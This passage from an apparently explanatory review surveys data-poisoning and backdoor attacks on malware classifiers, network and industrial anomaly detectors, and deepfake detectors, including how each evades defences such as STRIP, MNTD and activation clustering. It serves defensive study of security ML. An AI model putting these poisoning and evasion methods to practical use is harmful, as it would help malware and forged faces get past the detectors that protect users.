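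MalConv already responds to the bytes that make up the latent trigger, whereas the detector in the invented stop-sign example had to learn to respond to the sticker. The update therefore mainly has to train the decision layers to classify this combination of responses as benign. With full knowledge of the network, D'Onghia and colleagues needed 32 poisoned files, about one for every thousand benign files in the update. All 4,000 malware samples containing the trigger then evaded detection.

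The attack was much weaker without access to the network's weights. An attacker who knew 20% of the original training data reached a 38% success rate at a 3% poisoning rate, and one who knew none of it reached 32% at a 9% poisoning rate. These attackers had to design the trigger using a substitute network, whose latent coordinates may not match those of the real one. The poisoning rates are uncertain because D'Onghia and colleagues equate them with 15,000 and 45,000 files, which fits the size of the original training set but not that of the much smaller update.

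### Why STRIP and MNTD failed

D'Onghia and colleagues tested two defences that had shown some success against earlier backdoors in malware detectors. For STRIP, they cut each program into short pieces and randomly replaced some with pieces of a clean program. The predictions for triggered programs differed somewhat from those for clean programs, but not enough to tell the two apart reliably. This is probably because the trigger depends on extensive changes to the file, which replacing pieces destroys.

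MNTD inspects models for backdoors, the kind of task that the US research program TrojAI also set for malware detectors. The defender trains many "shadow" models, some clean and some with backdoors, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. With 400 shadow copies of MalConv, MNTD did little better than guessing. D'Onghia and colleagues think this is because the shadow models' backdoors used only fixed-byte triggers, so the classifier wasn't trained on the effects of a latent trigger. They also had to use much less training data and fewer shadow models than planned, which may have contributed. They suggest applying both defences directly to latent vectors, but didn't test this.

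They didn't test a poison filter either. The poisoned files all have high values in the same latent coordinates, so they might form a group, but 32 files among 32,000 would be hard to find. Under Tran and colleagues' proof, spectral signatures are guaranteed to work here only if the squared distance between the poisoned and clean means is about 6,000 times the largest ordinary variance.

The attack puts its bytes in parts of the file that contain no code, so a company could also take the cruder step of overwriting those parts with zeros before training and scanning. However, malware often hides encrypted or compressed code in unusual places, and the detector would lose that evidence too.

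### Backdoors for one family of malware

The backdoors described so far work for any malware that carries the trigger. But malware authors have little reason to protect anyone else's malware, so a backdoor can be made harder to find by limiting it to the attacker's own. In Jigsaw Puzzle, a 2023 attack on Android malware detectors, the trigger works only in combination with latent patterns that the attacker's malware family already has. A defender who found the trigger and tested it on other malware would see little effect. TaCT similarly limited its trigger to images from one source class.

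D'Onghia and colleagues single out the Jigsaw Puzzle paper for its thorough tests of defences. The paper found that MNTD could still detect earlier backdoors in malware detectors, and it introduced a selective backdoor to avoid this. The attacked detectors used hand-designed features, so the results may not carry over to networks such as MalConv.

### Making harmless files look malicious

The attacker may not have enough benign files that resemble malware. Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAMP*, alter harmless programs so that they look more like malware to a detector, then add the trigger. The programs still work and keep their benign labels, but their latent vectors move towards the malware region. When a company fine-tunes the detector on them, the trigger consistently predicts the benign labels, which otherwise look wrong.

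Xin and colleagues report that this greatly increases attack success compared with using the trigger alone, especially when little of the training data is poisoned. D'Onghia and colleagues had found a similar but smaller effect, in which their backdoor worked slightly better when they poisoned programs that the detector already mistook for malware.

In latent space, this kind of poison resembles dirty-label poison, because its features match one class but its label is for another. That could make it easier to find, since activation clustering works well on some dirty-label attacks, but Xin and colleagues found that representative defences gave only limited protection. RAMP requires the attacker to query the detector and see its scores before the update, so a company could make the attack harder by returning only a verdict.

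### False labels from antivirus engines

The attacks above leave the antivirus verdicts correct. An attacker can also tamper with the labels a labelling service produces, according to MITRE's *Data* entry on supply-chain attacks through training data. Two recent attacks do this without breaking into the service, by exploiting differences in how antivirus engines and learned detectors judge a file.

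AndroVenom, a "label spoofing" attack published in March 2025, hides a malicious file inside a harmless Android app so that antivirus engines label the app as malware. Many learned detectors don't analyze the part of the app that contains the file, so adding it doesn't change their input. A detector trained on this label learns to classify a harmless app as malicious. The attack fails if the detector analyzes that part, and it can only make harmless apps look malicious.

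Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, remove both restrictions for Windows programs. Antivirus engines often rely on signatures, which match particular bytes, while learned detectors combine evidence from much of the file. Changing a few bytes can therefore reverse the antivirus label but barely move the file in the detector's feature space. In the paper's principal-component plot, the altered malware largely overlapped with the originals.

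This lets an attacker who controls only files create false labels. The attack is targeted poisoning, so the original file needs no trigger. The attacker can use it to get malware accepted as benign or a competitor's harmless program blocked.

Yang, Wang and colleagues tested 13 antivirus engines separately. On average, they changed the verdict from malicious to benign for 91% of malware. They report an average of 86% for changing verdicts from benign to malicious, but this excludes three engines for which they found no working method. Counting those three as zero lowers the average to 66%.

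They then combined the verdicts of all 13 engines and used the resulting labels to train eight learned detectors. The attack targeted 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs. With five poisoned variants of each target in the training data, the detectors misclassified 56% of the targets on average. With 100 variants of each, they misclassified 92%. In that case, each target's variants made up 0.06% of the training set, and the variants of all 60 targets together made up 3.7%. The average F1 score, which reflects both missed malware and false alarms, fell by at most 0.15 percentage points on clean test files. The attack still succeeded 82% of the time against the strongest of six defences.

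Dey and Islam's nearest-neighbour test for flipped labels might miss this poison. Malware labelled as benign should have mostly malicious neighbours, but 100 variants of the same program would also be neighbours of each other, all with the same false label. A company could remove near-duplicates before running the test, which might also have caught the ransomware variants in 2020. But the results with five variants suggest that it would have to remove nearly all the near-duplicates.

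### Stricter rules for labels

Yang, Wang and colleagues also uploaded altered versions of 30 harmless and 30 malicious programs to VirusTotal. The average number of engines that flagged the harmless programs rose from 0 to 25.9. Many datasets count a file as malware when about ten engines flag it, so these programs would be mislabeled as malware. For the malicious programs, the average fell from 52.4 to 29.4, which is still far too many for a benign label, so the test doesn't show that malware can pass as benign on VirusTotal.

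A stricter labelling rule would weaken both attacks. EMBER counts a program as malicious only if at least 40 engines flag it, a threshold that a typical altered program of either kind would not reach. D'Onghia and colleagues used a stricter rule for their own dataset, keeping malware only if at least 90% of engines detected it and benign files only if none did. At the average detection counts in the VirusTotal test, this rule would exclude both the altered malware and the altered harmless programs.

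Such a rule doesn't stop Severi and colleagues' attack, because the poisoned files are harmless and correctly labelled. The rule also discards new malware that few engines recognise yet, and a company needs examples of that malware to keep its detector up to date.

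## Network traffic and industrial anomaly detectors

Malware detectors learn from labelled examples of harmful and harmless files. Operators of computer networks and industrial plants often have few recorded attacks, so many train an anomaly detector on normal data alone. It learns what normal traffic or sensor readings look like and flags whatever doesn't fit. An attacker who can add to the training data doesn't need false labels, because the detector treats everything in that data as normal.

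### A traffic monitor built on principal components

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, poisoned a detector that looks for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic. It monitored Abilene, a US backbone network with 12 entry points. Every five minutes it received a vector $y$ of traffic volumes on 54 links. Normal traffic stays close to a space of few dimensions, so the detector computes the first four principal components of a week's traffic and splits each new vector into two parts:

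$$y = y_n + y_a.$$

Here $y_n$ lies in the space spanned by the components, called the normal subspace, and $y_a$ is the residual. The detector raises an alarm when $\|y_a\|^2$ exceeds a threshold. It retrains every week, after dropping any traffic it flagged.

The attacker controls one entry point and can add traffic but not remove any. During the week before the attack, they send extra traffic, called chaff, along the route the attack will take. They vary the amount, which increases the variance along that route and turns the normal subspace towards it, so the attack leaves a smaller residual.

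A two-dimensional example shows how far this can go. Suppose that normal traffic has a variance of 4 along $x$ and 1 along $y$, and that the detector keeps one component. That component is the $x$ axis, so the residual is the $y$ coordinate, and an attack at (0,7) lies seven standard deviations from normal. Now let 10% of the training points be poison, half at (0,7) and half at (0,−7). The variances become

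$$0.9\times4 = 3.6 \;\text{ along } x, \qquad 0.9\times1+0.1\times49 = 5.8 \;\text{ along } y.$$

The main axis flips to $y$, so the residual is now the $x$ coordinate, and an attack at (0,7) or even (0,70) has a residual of zero. The spectral signatures filter looks for poison along the direction of greatest variance, whereas this detector treats that direction as normal.

On the real network, the subspace turned only part of the way. The detector missed 4% of simulated attacks when trained on clean data. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), an earlier abstract from the same group, reported that an attacker who knew only the current traffic at their own entry point could double this miss rate by adding 4% more traffic to the poisoned links, and raise it to 24% by adding 10%. An attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic,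 could raise it to 38% by adding 10%, and to over 90% by adding about 30%. Using more principal components did not protect the detector.

### A little more each week

In the two-dimensional example, last week's detector would have flagged the points at (0,±7) and dropped them before retraining. The attacker can avoid this by starting with poison closer to the axis and moving it outward each week. If the detector flags anything more than three standard deviations from its main axis, and 10% of each week's points are poison, then poison at $y=\pm3$ isn't flagged. It raises the variance along $y$ to 1.8, which moves the next week's limit to 4.0. Poison at ±4 moves the limit to 4.7, and poison at ±4.7 moves it to 5.3. In the fourth week, poison at ±5.25 raises the variance along $y$ to 3.66, slightly more than the 3.6 along $x$, so the main axis switches from $x$ to $y$.

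Rubinstein and colleagues call this gradual poisoning the Boiling Frog attack. When the chaff grew by 5% a week for three weeks, the attacker had a 50% chance of escaping detection. They tested the attack on simulated traffic whose pattern stayed the same from week to week, because the real Abilene traffic changed so much that even the unpoisoned detector did not work consistently over several weeks.

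A defender could compare each new model with a much older one. In the example, the original detector would flag the fourth week's poison immediately. But on a network that changes as much as Abilene did, an old detector would also flag a lot of harmless traffic.

### Replacing the variance

ANTIDOTE, the defence that gives the 2009 paper its name, chooses directions by a measure of spread that a minority of extreme points can't dominate. This is the median absolute deviation,

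$$\mathrm{MAD}(r_1,\dots,r_n) = 1.486\;\mathrm{median}_i\,\big|\,r_i-\mathrm{median}_j\,r_j\,\big|,$$

where the $r_i$ are the positions of the points along a candidate direction. The factor 1.486 makes it equal the standard deviation for Gaussian data. No simple formula gives the best direction, so the method tries a grid of angles and refines the best one. It also sets its alarm threshold from medians, and assumes a Laplace distribution for the residuals, because they included more extreme values than a Gaussian allows.

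In the example with poison at (0,±7), the direction with the greatest MAD turns by about 12 degrees instead of 90. An attack at (0,7) still has a residual of 6.8, so the detector catches it. On Abilene data with 35% poisoning, Rubinstein and colleagues show that the ordinary first component swung sharply towards the attacked route, while the robust one moved much less. They report that ANTIDOTE performed about as well as the original detector on clean data and far better on poisoned data. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) report in *Integrity Attack Case Study* that the poisoned robust detector also raised significantly fewer false alarms. A median gives no protection once most of the data is poison, but an attacker sending that much chaff would be conspicuous.

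### Autoencoders and contaminated sensor data

Deep anomaly detectors often use an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short latent vector and then tries to reconstruct the input from that vector. The reconstruction error is the anomaly score. An autoencoder with only linear layers, trained with squared error, learns the same subspace as principal component analysis (PCA), while nonlinear layers let it learn a curved region. Attack data in the training set can teach the autoencoder to reconstruct attacks.

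In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) studied how well autoencoders withstand poisoning when they are repeatedly retrained on data from an industrial plant. In later work with Battista Biggio, they showed that an attacker can poison such detectors by faking the signals of compromised sensors during retraining. Training data can also be corrupted by accident, when someone assembles it from old plant records and overlooks an attack in them.

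In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) used recordings from SWaT, a water treatment plant built for security research, to measure how much such attack data harms detectors. They trained 11 detectors on normal readings, five on a random sample of 50,000 and six on all the training data. To contaminate the training data, they added attack readings equal to between 1% and 10% of the normal ones, chosen at random or by their closeness to the average normal reading. In a third test, adding mild noise to some normal readings had little effect. The table shows F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 1. The last column gives the largest fall in F1 in any test.

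| Detector | What it measures | F1, clean training data | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence autoencoder | Reconstruction error over 30 readings | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Density compared with nearby points | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector | Angles to nearby points | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error of one reading | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training point | 0.848 | 0.648 |
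| One-class support vector machine | Position relative to a learned boundary | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | Reconstruction error from the main components | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histograms | Rarity of each sensor value by itself | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based detector | Distance from large clusters | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | Random splits needed to isolate a reading | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from a robustly estimated centre | 0.726 | 0.126 |

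The five detectors that scored best on clean data lost the most under contamination. At 1% random contamination, scores fell to 0.398 for the local outlier factor, 0.335 for nearest neighbours, 0.305 for the angle-based detector and 0.440 for the sequence autoencoder. The ordinary autoencoder declined more gradually, to 0.566 at 10%. Ozbek and colleagues chose the settings of both autoencoders partly by how well they withstood one kind of contamination, so less carefully tuned ones may do worse. Isolation forest lost nothing, but it missed 42% of attacks even when its training data were clean.

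Nearest-neighbour methods probably fail so quickly because even a few attack readings in the training set give similar attacks close neighbours. The experiment may exaggerate this because the researchers split the readings at random for every detector except the sequence autoencoder. Of two readings taken moments apart in the same attack, one could end up in the training data and the other in the test data. An attack unlike any in the training set would have fewer close neighbours there.

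PCA's small loss is compatible with the Abilene results because this contamination wasn't designed to rotate PCA's components. Real attacks on a plant affect different sensors, so they spread variance over many directions. The researchers also scaled every sensor value to between 0 and 1, which limits how far a single reading can shift a component. The robust covariance estimate didn't help here either, since the detector that used it lost more than PCA.

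### Holding normal traffic together in latent space

An autoencoder has no reason to keep normal data in one part of its latent space. Nkashama, Félicien and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, gave it one by adding a term to the training loss:

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\|z-c\|^2.$$

Here $\hat x$ is the reconstruction of input $x$, $z$ is its latent vector, $c$ is a centre that the network learns, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly $z$ is pulled towards $c$. The aim was for normal traffic to gather densely around $c$ and for attacks to remain more scattered.

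They also applied the constraint to DUAD, an autoencoder that repeatedly clusters its training data and keeps only the clusters with low variance. DAGMM, another method in their comparison, fits a mixture of Gaussians to the latent vectors and reconstruction errors. The table shows F1 scores in per cent, averaged over 20 runs, for training sets with no attack traffic and with 12% attack traffic.

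| Detector | KDDCUP, 0% | KDDCUP, 12% | NSL-KDD, 0% | NSL-KDD, 12% | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 0% | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 93.8 | 69.9 | 94.2 | 81.3 | 60.2 | 23.4 |
| Autoencoder with constraint | 94.7 | 93.3 | 92.4 | 91.8 | 63.0 | 42.0 |
| DUAD | 96.8 | 91.3 | 92.6 | 78.7 | 57.3 | 43.3 |
| DUAD with constraint | 97.6 | 91.0 | 92.4 | 91.5 | 67.5 | 43.7 |
| DAGMM | 93.8 | 40.7 | 86.0 | 77.7 | 41.7 | 15.9 |

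The constraint prevented nearly all the damage to the plain autoencoder on KDDCUP, which is more than 20 years old, and on NSL-KDD, its cleaned-up version. It prevented only part of the damage on the more realistic CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Nkashama and colleagues point out that some attacks in this dataset overlap with normal traffic, so pulling normal traffic together pulls those attacks in as well. With 12% contamination, DUAD did about as well on this dataset with or without the constraint.

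Why the constraint works isn't obvious, because the network could satisfy it by shrinking the whole latent space around $c$ and having the decoder enlarge it again. Attacks would then be just as easy to reconstruct. Training evidently doesn't do this completely.

Both groups used labelled attacks to choose each detector's alarm threshold. An operator who has only normal data would have to set the threshold from the training data, which may be contaminated.

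### A backdoor in harmless packets

An operator who has labelled attacks can train an ordinary classifier to tell malicious traffic from benign. An attacker can then plant a backdoor much as in a malware detector, with "benign" as the target class. But the classifier's inputs are statistics that a separate program computes from the packets, such as the average packet size or the variation in timing, and an attacker usually can't edit those directly.

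Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *PCAP-Backdoor*, therefore put the trigger into the packets. The attacker controls one device and contributes only its benign traffic, which keeps its correct label. The attacker inserts short bursts of extra packets that follow the network protocols closely enough to avoid warnings in Wireshark, a common tool for inspecting traffic. The bursts shift the traffic's statistics, and this shift is the trigger that later makes malicious traffic look benign.

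With 2% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate was 78% to 98% for four attacks on an industrial control system. On a network of household and office devices, it was 92% to 98% for three kinds of attack but only 39% for the Mirai botnet, probably because a single device contributed little traffic to that dataset. Chathoth and Lee state that poisoning 1% or less of the data is enough, and they tested poisoning rates down to 0.5%, but their detailed success rates are for 2%.

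They also report that activation clustering failed to find the backdoor. They took traffic that the classifier labelled benign, which included both actually benign traffic and malicious traffic with the trigger, and split its last-layer activations into two clusters. Triggered traffic appeared in both. The silhouette score was 0.62 for two clusters and 0.73 for three, which they take as a sign that the backdoor is well hidden.

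That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Benign traffic from several devices can form more than one cluster, so two may be the wrong number of clusters, as it was for some poisoned image classes. A density-based method could still find triggered traffic in small, separate clusters. The test also used triggered attacks from after deployment, whereas a poison filter would be applied to the benign training traffic that carries the trigger.

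### How many flows is 0.001%?

Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) report effective backdoors at a much lower poisoning rate of 0.001% in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*. Their detector classifies flows, which are records summarising an exchange between two computers by features such as duration and packet rate. They used the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset, which contains 16,232,944 flows. If they had trained on 80% of them, 0.001% would be about 130 poisoned flows. The actual number is probably somewhat lower, because they removed invalid records and left out the rarer attacks.

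So the poisoning rate is tiny mainly because the dataset is huge. The count of 130 flows is between the 57 face images and the 250 documents that were enough in earlier experiments, and it wasn't always enough here. For one trigger on password-guessing attacks, the success rate was 28% at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, 79% at 0.002% and 100% at 0.005%, or about 650 flows. Triggers that used timing features needed less poisoned data than those that used packet rates, although two packet-rate features together reached nearly 100% success even at the lowest poisoning rates.

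Some of these triggers may be impossible in real traffic. For instance, packets per second depends on flow duration, so an attacker who changes one usually changes the other. Chathoth and Lee's attack avoids this problem because it alters the packets, and the feature program then computes the resulting feature values.

### Comparing a suspect detector with a clean copy

Spelter and colleagues search for the trigger by testing each feature for the smallest change that makes most malicious flows appear benign. This isn't enough by itself, because even a clean detector is very sensitive to some features. When the trigger was the rate of packets sent back to the source, 20 other features ranked above it.

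They therefore use distillation, training a second network of the same design to imitate the first on a small set of trusted data. The trusted data don't contain the trigger, so the copy should not learn the backdoor. They run the same search on both networks and rank the features by how much the results differ. The packet-rate trigger then came first, with a score of 0.986. A trigger in flow duration also came first, scoring 1.070 against 0.667 for the next feature.

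The poisoned feature did not always score highest, contrary to the paper's claim that it always stood out. When the trigger was the total time between returning packets, that feature scored 0.889 and an unpoisoned one scored 0.914. A defender would still have found it by checking the two highest-scoring features. Searching one feature at a time could also miss a trigger that works only when several features change together.

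Once defenders know the trigger, they can delete matching flows and retrain, or prune the neurons that respond to it and fine-tune the network on clean data. Pruning reduced the success rate of password-guessing attacks to 3% or less at four of five poisoning rates. At the fifth, 0.005%, 26% of triggered flows still evaded detection. This was the lowest rate at which the attack had always succeeded before pruning.

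### Following the trigger through the network

Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, use data that contain the trigger instead of a trusted copy. Their method works on networks with ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their input is negative. For any one flow, the neurons that remain active form paths from the input features to the output. Along those paths the network is just a weighted sum, so feature $j$ contributes

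$$\phi_j = \beta_j x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is its value and $\beta_j$ is the combined weight of its active paths. The method clusters the flows that the detector calls benign by these contributions. It then compares each smaller cluster with the largest one to see which features differ most. Activation clustering could flag the same flows, but it wouldn't show which input feature was responsible.

In the main test, the trigger was a maximum "time to live" of 66. This packet field limits how many routers a packet can pass through, and its maximum was between 62 and 64 in the clean data. The attacker put the trigger on 1% of the flows and relabelled the malicious ones as benign. The method placed 3,233 of 3,236 triggered flows in a separate cluster and correctly identified the feature containing the trigger. With a second trigger value in the minimum time to live, the method separated the triggered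 flows less well, leaving 430 of 3,573 in the main cluster.

To remove the backdoor, Høyheim and colleagues zeroed the weights that lead from the trigger feature into the paths commonly used by flows with the trigger. Without retraining, this raised accuracy on malicious flows with the trigger from 5.19% to 90.91% and lowered accuracy on malicious flows without it from 91.34% to 90.91%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 10,000 flows, 231 of them malicious. If so, the drop from 91.34% to 90.91% means one fewer flow was classified correctly.

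This backdoor was easy to find and remove. Counting values would have revealed a time to live that never occurs in normal traffic, and the detector loses little when it ignores that field. If the trigger used a feature such as flow duration, cutting the paths from that feature could remove evidence that the detector needs. The same problem arises when a backdoor direction overlaps with ordinary evidence for a class. The poison was also common, at roughly 12,000 training flows, and a cluster of 130 among 13 million would be much harder to find. The method needs data with the trigger, so it can't help a defender who has only the finished model, as in the TrojAI program's network-traffic rounds.

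### Poison that looks like ordinary change

All these detectors need retraining as networks change, and new software can produce traffic as unfamiliar as an attack. A system that selects unfamiliar samples for retraining may therefore select poisoned samples too. In *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Yudin, Reddy and colleagues try to separate poisoned samples from new ones using a detector that already contains the backdoor. They add increasing amounts of noise to a sample and measure how much the detector's score for "malicious" changes. They expect the score to change more for samples with the trigger than for new ones, because noise damages the trigger. Their preliminary results on network traffic and Android malware support this.

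RPP, the noise-based poison filter for images, makes the opposite assumption and flags samples whose predictions change too little. Either assumption can be right, depending on the trigger, because a visible patch survives slight noise but a trigger that depends on exact feature values may not. The amount of noise also matters, since too little leaves any trigger intact and too much changes the scores of clean samples.

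## Deepfake and face-spoofing detectors

A deepfake detector decides whether a picture of a face is real or fake. A fake may be entirely generated, or it may be a real picture with the face swapped or the expression changed. A good fake can look just like a real photograph, with only faint traces to give it away, such as odd textures or a slight boundary around a pasted-in face. People can't reliably check the labels by eye, as they could with stop signs and speed-limit signs, so even falsely labelled images may go unnoticed, as Yuan, Dong and Li (2025) point out in *Where the Devil Hides*.

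The detector also has only two classes, which weakens several defences. If 1% of a balanced training set is clean-label poison, it makes up 2% of the real faces, whereas the same rate in CIFAR-10 would make up 10% of the target class. Methods that look for one class unlike the others, such as SCAn and SCR, have only one other class to compare it with.

Cao and Gong (2021), in *Understanding the Security of Deepfake Detection*, put a chessboard grid on 5% of the training faces and labelled them all real. The detector then classified fakes as real when they had the grid. Flipping about a quarter of the labels lowered accuracy by only four percentage points. They also found that, even without poisoning, detectors that were 94% to 99% accurate did little better than guessing on fakes from a method they had not been trained on.

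### A trigger that ends up in both classes

To cope with new forgery methods, some detectors learn from real faces alone and make their own fakes during training. Face X-ray blends the faces of two people, while SBI blends two altered copies of the same photograph. The network learns to recognise the blending boundary, which many forgery methods leave behind. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoned Forgery Face*, write such a fake as

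$$x_{\text{fake}} = M\odot T(x')+(1-M)\odot x.$$

Here $x$ supplies the surroundings and $x'$ supplies the pasted region. The mask $M$ is 1 inside that region and 0 outside, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $T$ makes small changes, such as shifting the face by a few pixels or altering its colour.

Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to some real faces without changing their labels. When SBI makes a fake from one of these faces, it copies the trigger too. Most triggers look much the same after a small shift, so the trigger appears about as often in training images labeled "fake" as in those labeled "real", and it no longer predicts either label. Liang and colleagues call this the backdoor label conflict. Adaptive-Blend deliberately creates a milder conflict to hide its poisoned data, but here the detector's own training method creates the conflict and weakens the attack.

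Liang and colleagues solve this with a trigger that looks different after a shift. Moving a pattern of one-pixel-wide light and dark stripes by one pixel turns every light stripe dark, whereas moving a large smooth patch changes only its edges. They therefore train a generator to produce patterns with strong contrast between neighbouring pixels. The detector can then learn that the intact pattern means "real" and the shifted one means "fake". Patterns optimised for small shifts worked best, probably because the detectors move the pasted face only slightly.

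BD-AUC measures the attack's success as the probability that the detector ranks a random fake with the trigger as more real than a random fake without it. A score of 50% means that the trigger has no effect. BD-AUC differs from attack success rate because a detector can rank a fake as more real than other fakes and still classify it as fake. The table gives BD-AUC in per cent for detectors trained on FaceForensics++, a standard collection of 1,000 real videos and their forged versions, with 10% of the videos poisoned. Xception was trained on ready-made fakes. The last two columns show results on datasets that were not used in training.

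| Detector | Trigger | FaceForensics++ | Celeb-DF | DFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | BadNets | 62.3 | 71.6 | 68.3 |
| Xception | Blend | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| Xception | Shift-sensitive | 99.7 | 99.1 | 95.9 |
| SBI | BadNets | 48.5 | 51.2 | 48.4 |
| SBI | Blend | 68.1 | 87.4 | 59.9 |
| SBI | Shift-sensitive | 84.5 | 97.4 | 79.6 |
| Face X-ray | BadNets | 48.1 | 47.6 | 48.9 |
| Face X-ray | Blend | 72.1 | 95.7 | 96.0 |
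| Face X-ray | Shift-sensitive | 79.8 | 99.0 | 98.6 |

The conflict is clear in the Blend attack, which falls from 99.7% on Xception to 68.1% on SBI. But the conflict doesn't reliably stop ordinary triggers, since Blend does almost as well as the new trigger against Face X-ray on the two unfamiliar datasets. The conflict may be milder there because Face X-ray combines pictures of two people's faces, and the second picture often has no trigger.

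Liang and colleagues tried four defences on SBI: fine-tuning on clean data, fine-pruning, NAD and anti-backdoor learning. BD-AUC stayed between 81% and 86%. Anti-backdoor learning relies on the network learning poisoned samples unusually fast, and the shifted copies labelled "fake" probably slow that learning down. Compressing the test images lowered BD-AUC to 78.4%, but it also made the detector worse at recognising ordinary fakes.

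They tried no poison filter, input screening or model inspection, and did not examine the latent space. A defender could also change how the detector makes its fakes. If some blends altered only the colour or sharpness of the pasted face, not its position, the intact trigger would appear in fakes again and the conflict would return.

The trigger may also be visible. In a test, 74 people judged 37% of the fakes with this trigger to be manipulated, compared with 50% to 88% for five other triggers. The test included no fakes without a trigger, so it doesn't show how much of the suspicion the trigger caused. Yuan and colleagues later noted a visible mesh in these images, as expected from a pattern with so much fine contrast.

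### Hiding the evidence for the correct label

Detectors that learn from ready-made fakes don't have this conflict, but clean labels still make an attack harder, because the network can usually learn to classify a real face, like an ordinary harmless program, without using the trigger. *Real is not True* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used poisoning rates of 0.5% to 2% with false labels and ten times those rates with correct labels. It reports success rates of up to 100%, but its trigger was designed to make even an unpoisoned detector classify fakes as real. The paper doesn't report how often the trigger works without poisoning, so it is unclear how much the poisoning contributed. It also tested no defences.

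As with malware, poisoning samples that are hard to classify makes the attack stronger. *A temporal chrominance trigger for clean-label backdoor attack against anti-spoof rebroadcast detection* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2022) measured this on a detector that distinguishes live faces from videos replayed in front of the camera. The trigger is a faint flicker in the blue part of the image. When 30% of the live training videos carried it, the attack success rate was 4.9% if those videos were chosen at random and 79.2% if they were the ones a substitute detector scored as least likely to be live. The rate rose to 99.4% when the chosen videos were also altered to weaken the features that marked them as live.

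The effect depends on the network, since random choice gave a 91.6% success rate against a different one. The attack also needs a lot of poisoned data. With 10% of the live videos poisoned, no version succeeded more than 6% of the time on the main network. Guo and colleagues did not test any defences.

Yuan and colleagues build the suppression into the trigger. Their generator produces a different faint pattern for each face and learns to make a helper detector misclassify the face, so the helper classifies a real face with the trigger as fake.

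Suppose that one coordinate of latent space measures evidence of forgery, with real faces around 1, fakes around 5 and the boundary at 3. An ordinary trigger leaves a real face at 1, where it already gets the correct label. A suppressing trigger moves it to 5. To fit the label "real", the network must learn to move the face back by more than 2 whenever the trigger is present. The same learned shift can carry a fake across the boundary. The generator has also learned to make fakes look real, which helps the attack. However, the success rate rises steeply as the poisoning rate goes from zero to 5%, so the trigger alone doesn't account for all of the attack's success.

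Without suppression, the attack still succeeded 84% to 87% of the time on four networks, compared with 96% to 98% with it.

The trigger also depends on a secret passcode. To make the network respond only to the correct passcode, the attacker adds patterns from other passcodes to about half the images of one class and keeps their correct labels, much like TaCT's cover images. Yuan and colleagues give the poisoning rate as 5%, but the attacker alters close to 30% of the training set when these images are included.

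In the dirty-label experiments, the attacker labels real faces as fake, so the trigger makes the detector reject real ones, whereas in the clean-label experiments the trigger makes fakes pass as real. The table shows attack success rates in per cent. The first two rows cover eight detectors, and the others cover one.

| Test | Dirty-label | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct passcode | 98.8–100 | 90.1–97.7 |
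| Wrong passcode, highest rate | 2.2 | 8.5 |
| No defence | 100 | 96.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.2 | 98.7 |
| Fine-pruning | 99.8 | 89.0 |
| NAD | 100 | 94.5 |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 100 | 84.2 |

Accuracy on clean images stayed within two percentage points of the unpoisoned detectors'. Yuan and colleagues also report high attack success rates on unfamiliar datasets, but clean accuracy on those datasets was only 47% to 65%, so the detectors misclassified many images even without a trigger.

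In a clean-label comparison on four detectors, Yuan and colleagues' attack succeeded 97.3% of the time on average, compared with 96.0% for Blend and 92.1% for Liang and colleagues' attack. All four detectors learn from ready-made fakes, so the comparison leaves out the detectors for which Liang and colleagues designed their trigger. It is unknown whether Yuan and colleagues' trigger would work on SBI or Face X-ray.

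Yuan and colleagues tried the same four defences as Liang and colleagues, and neither group tried a poison filter. A filter might find the poison, because it makes up 10% of the real faces, about three times the share at which Adaptive-Blend evaded SPECTRE. Suppression could also help the defender. It makes real faces look fake to an ordinary detector, and it worked on networks other than the helper. A company with a detector trained on trusted data could therefore look for images labelled "real" that this detector classifies as fake.

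Heavy blurring almost completely disabled the trigger. Yuan and colleagues consider blurring impractical because it spoils the picture, but a defender could blur a copy and flag the original if the detector's output changes from real to fake. This would work only if the blur left enough evidence of forgery for the detector to find.

### A smile as the trigger

All these triggers add a pattern to the pixels. *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a facial attribute instead. The attacker generates faces with unusually broad smiles, labels them as real and adds them to the training data. The attacker also adds generated faces without the trigger and correctly labels them as fake, because otherwise the detector tends to accept all the attacker's generated faces, with or without the trigger.

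The attack edits faces in the latent space of the image generator, not of the detector. In StyleGAN, a face generator, moving a latent vector in one direction widens the smile, and moving it in another makes the face younger. In most of the original training images, the mouth takes up less than 2.5% of the face, so a very broad smile is rare. A broad smile on a very young face is rarer still, which makes it easier for the detector to distinguish triggered faces from ordinary ones. With a moderate change to the smile, the attack succeeded 86.3% of the time, and making the face younger as well raised this to 95.1%.

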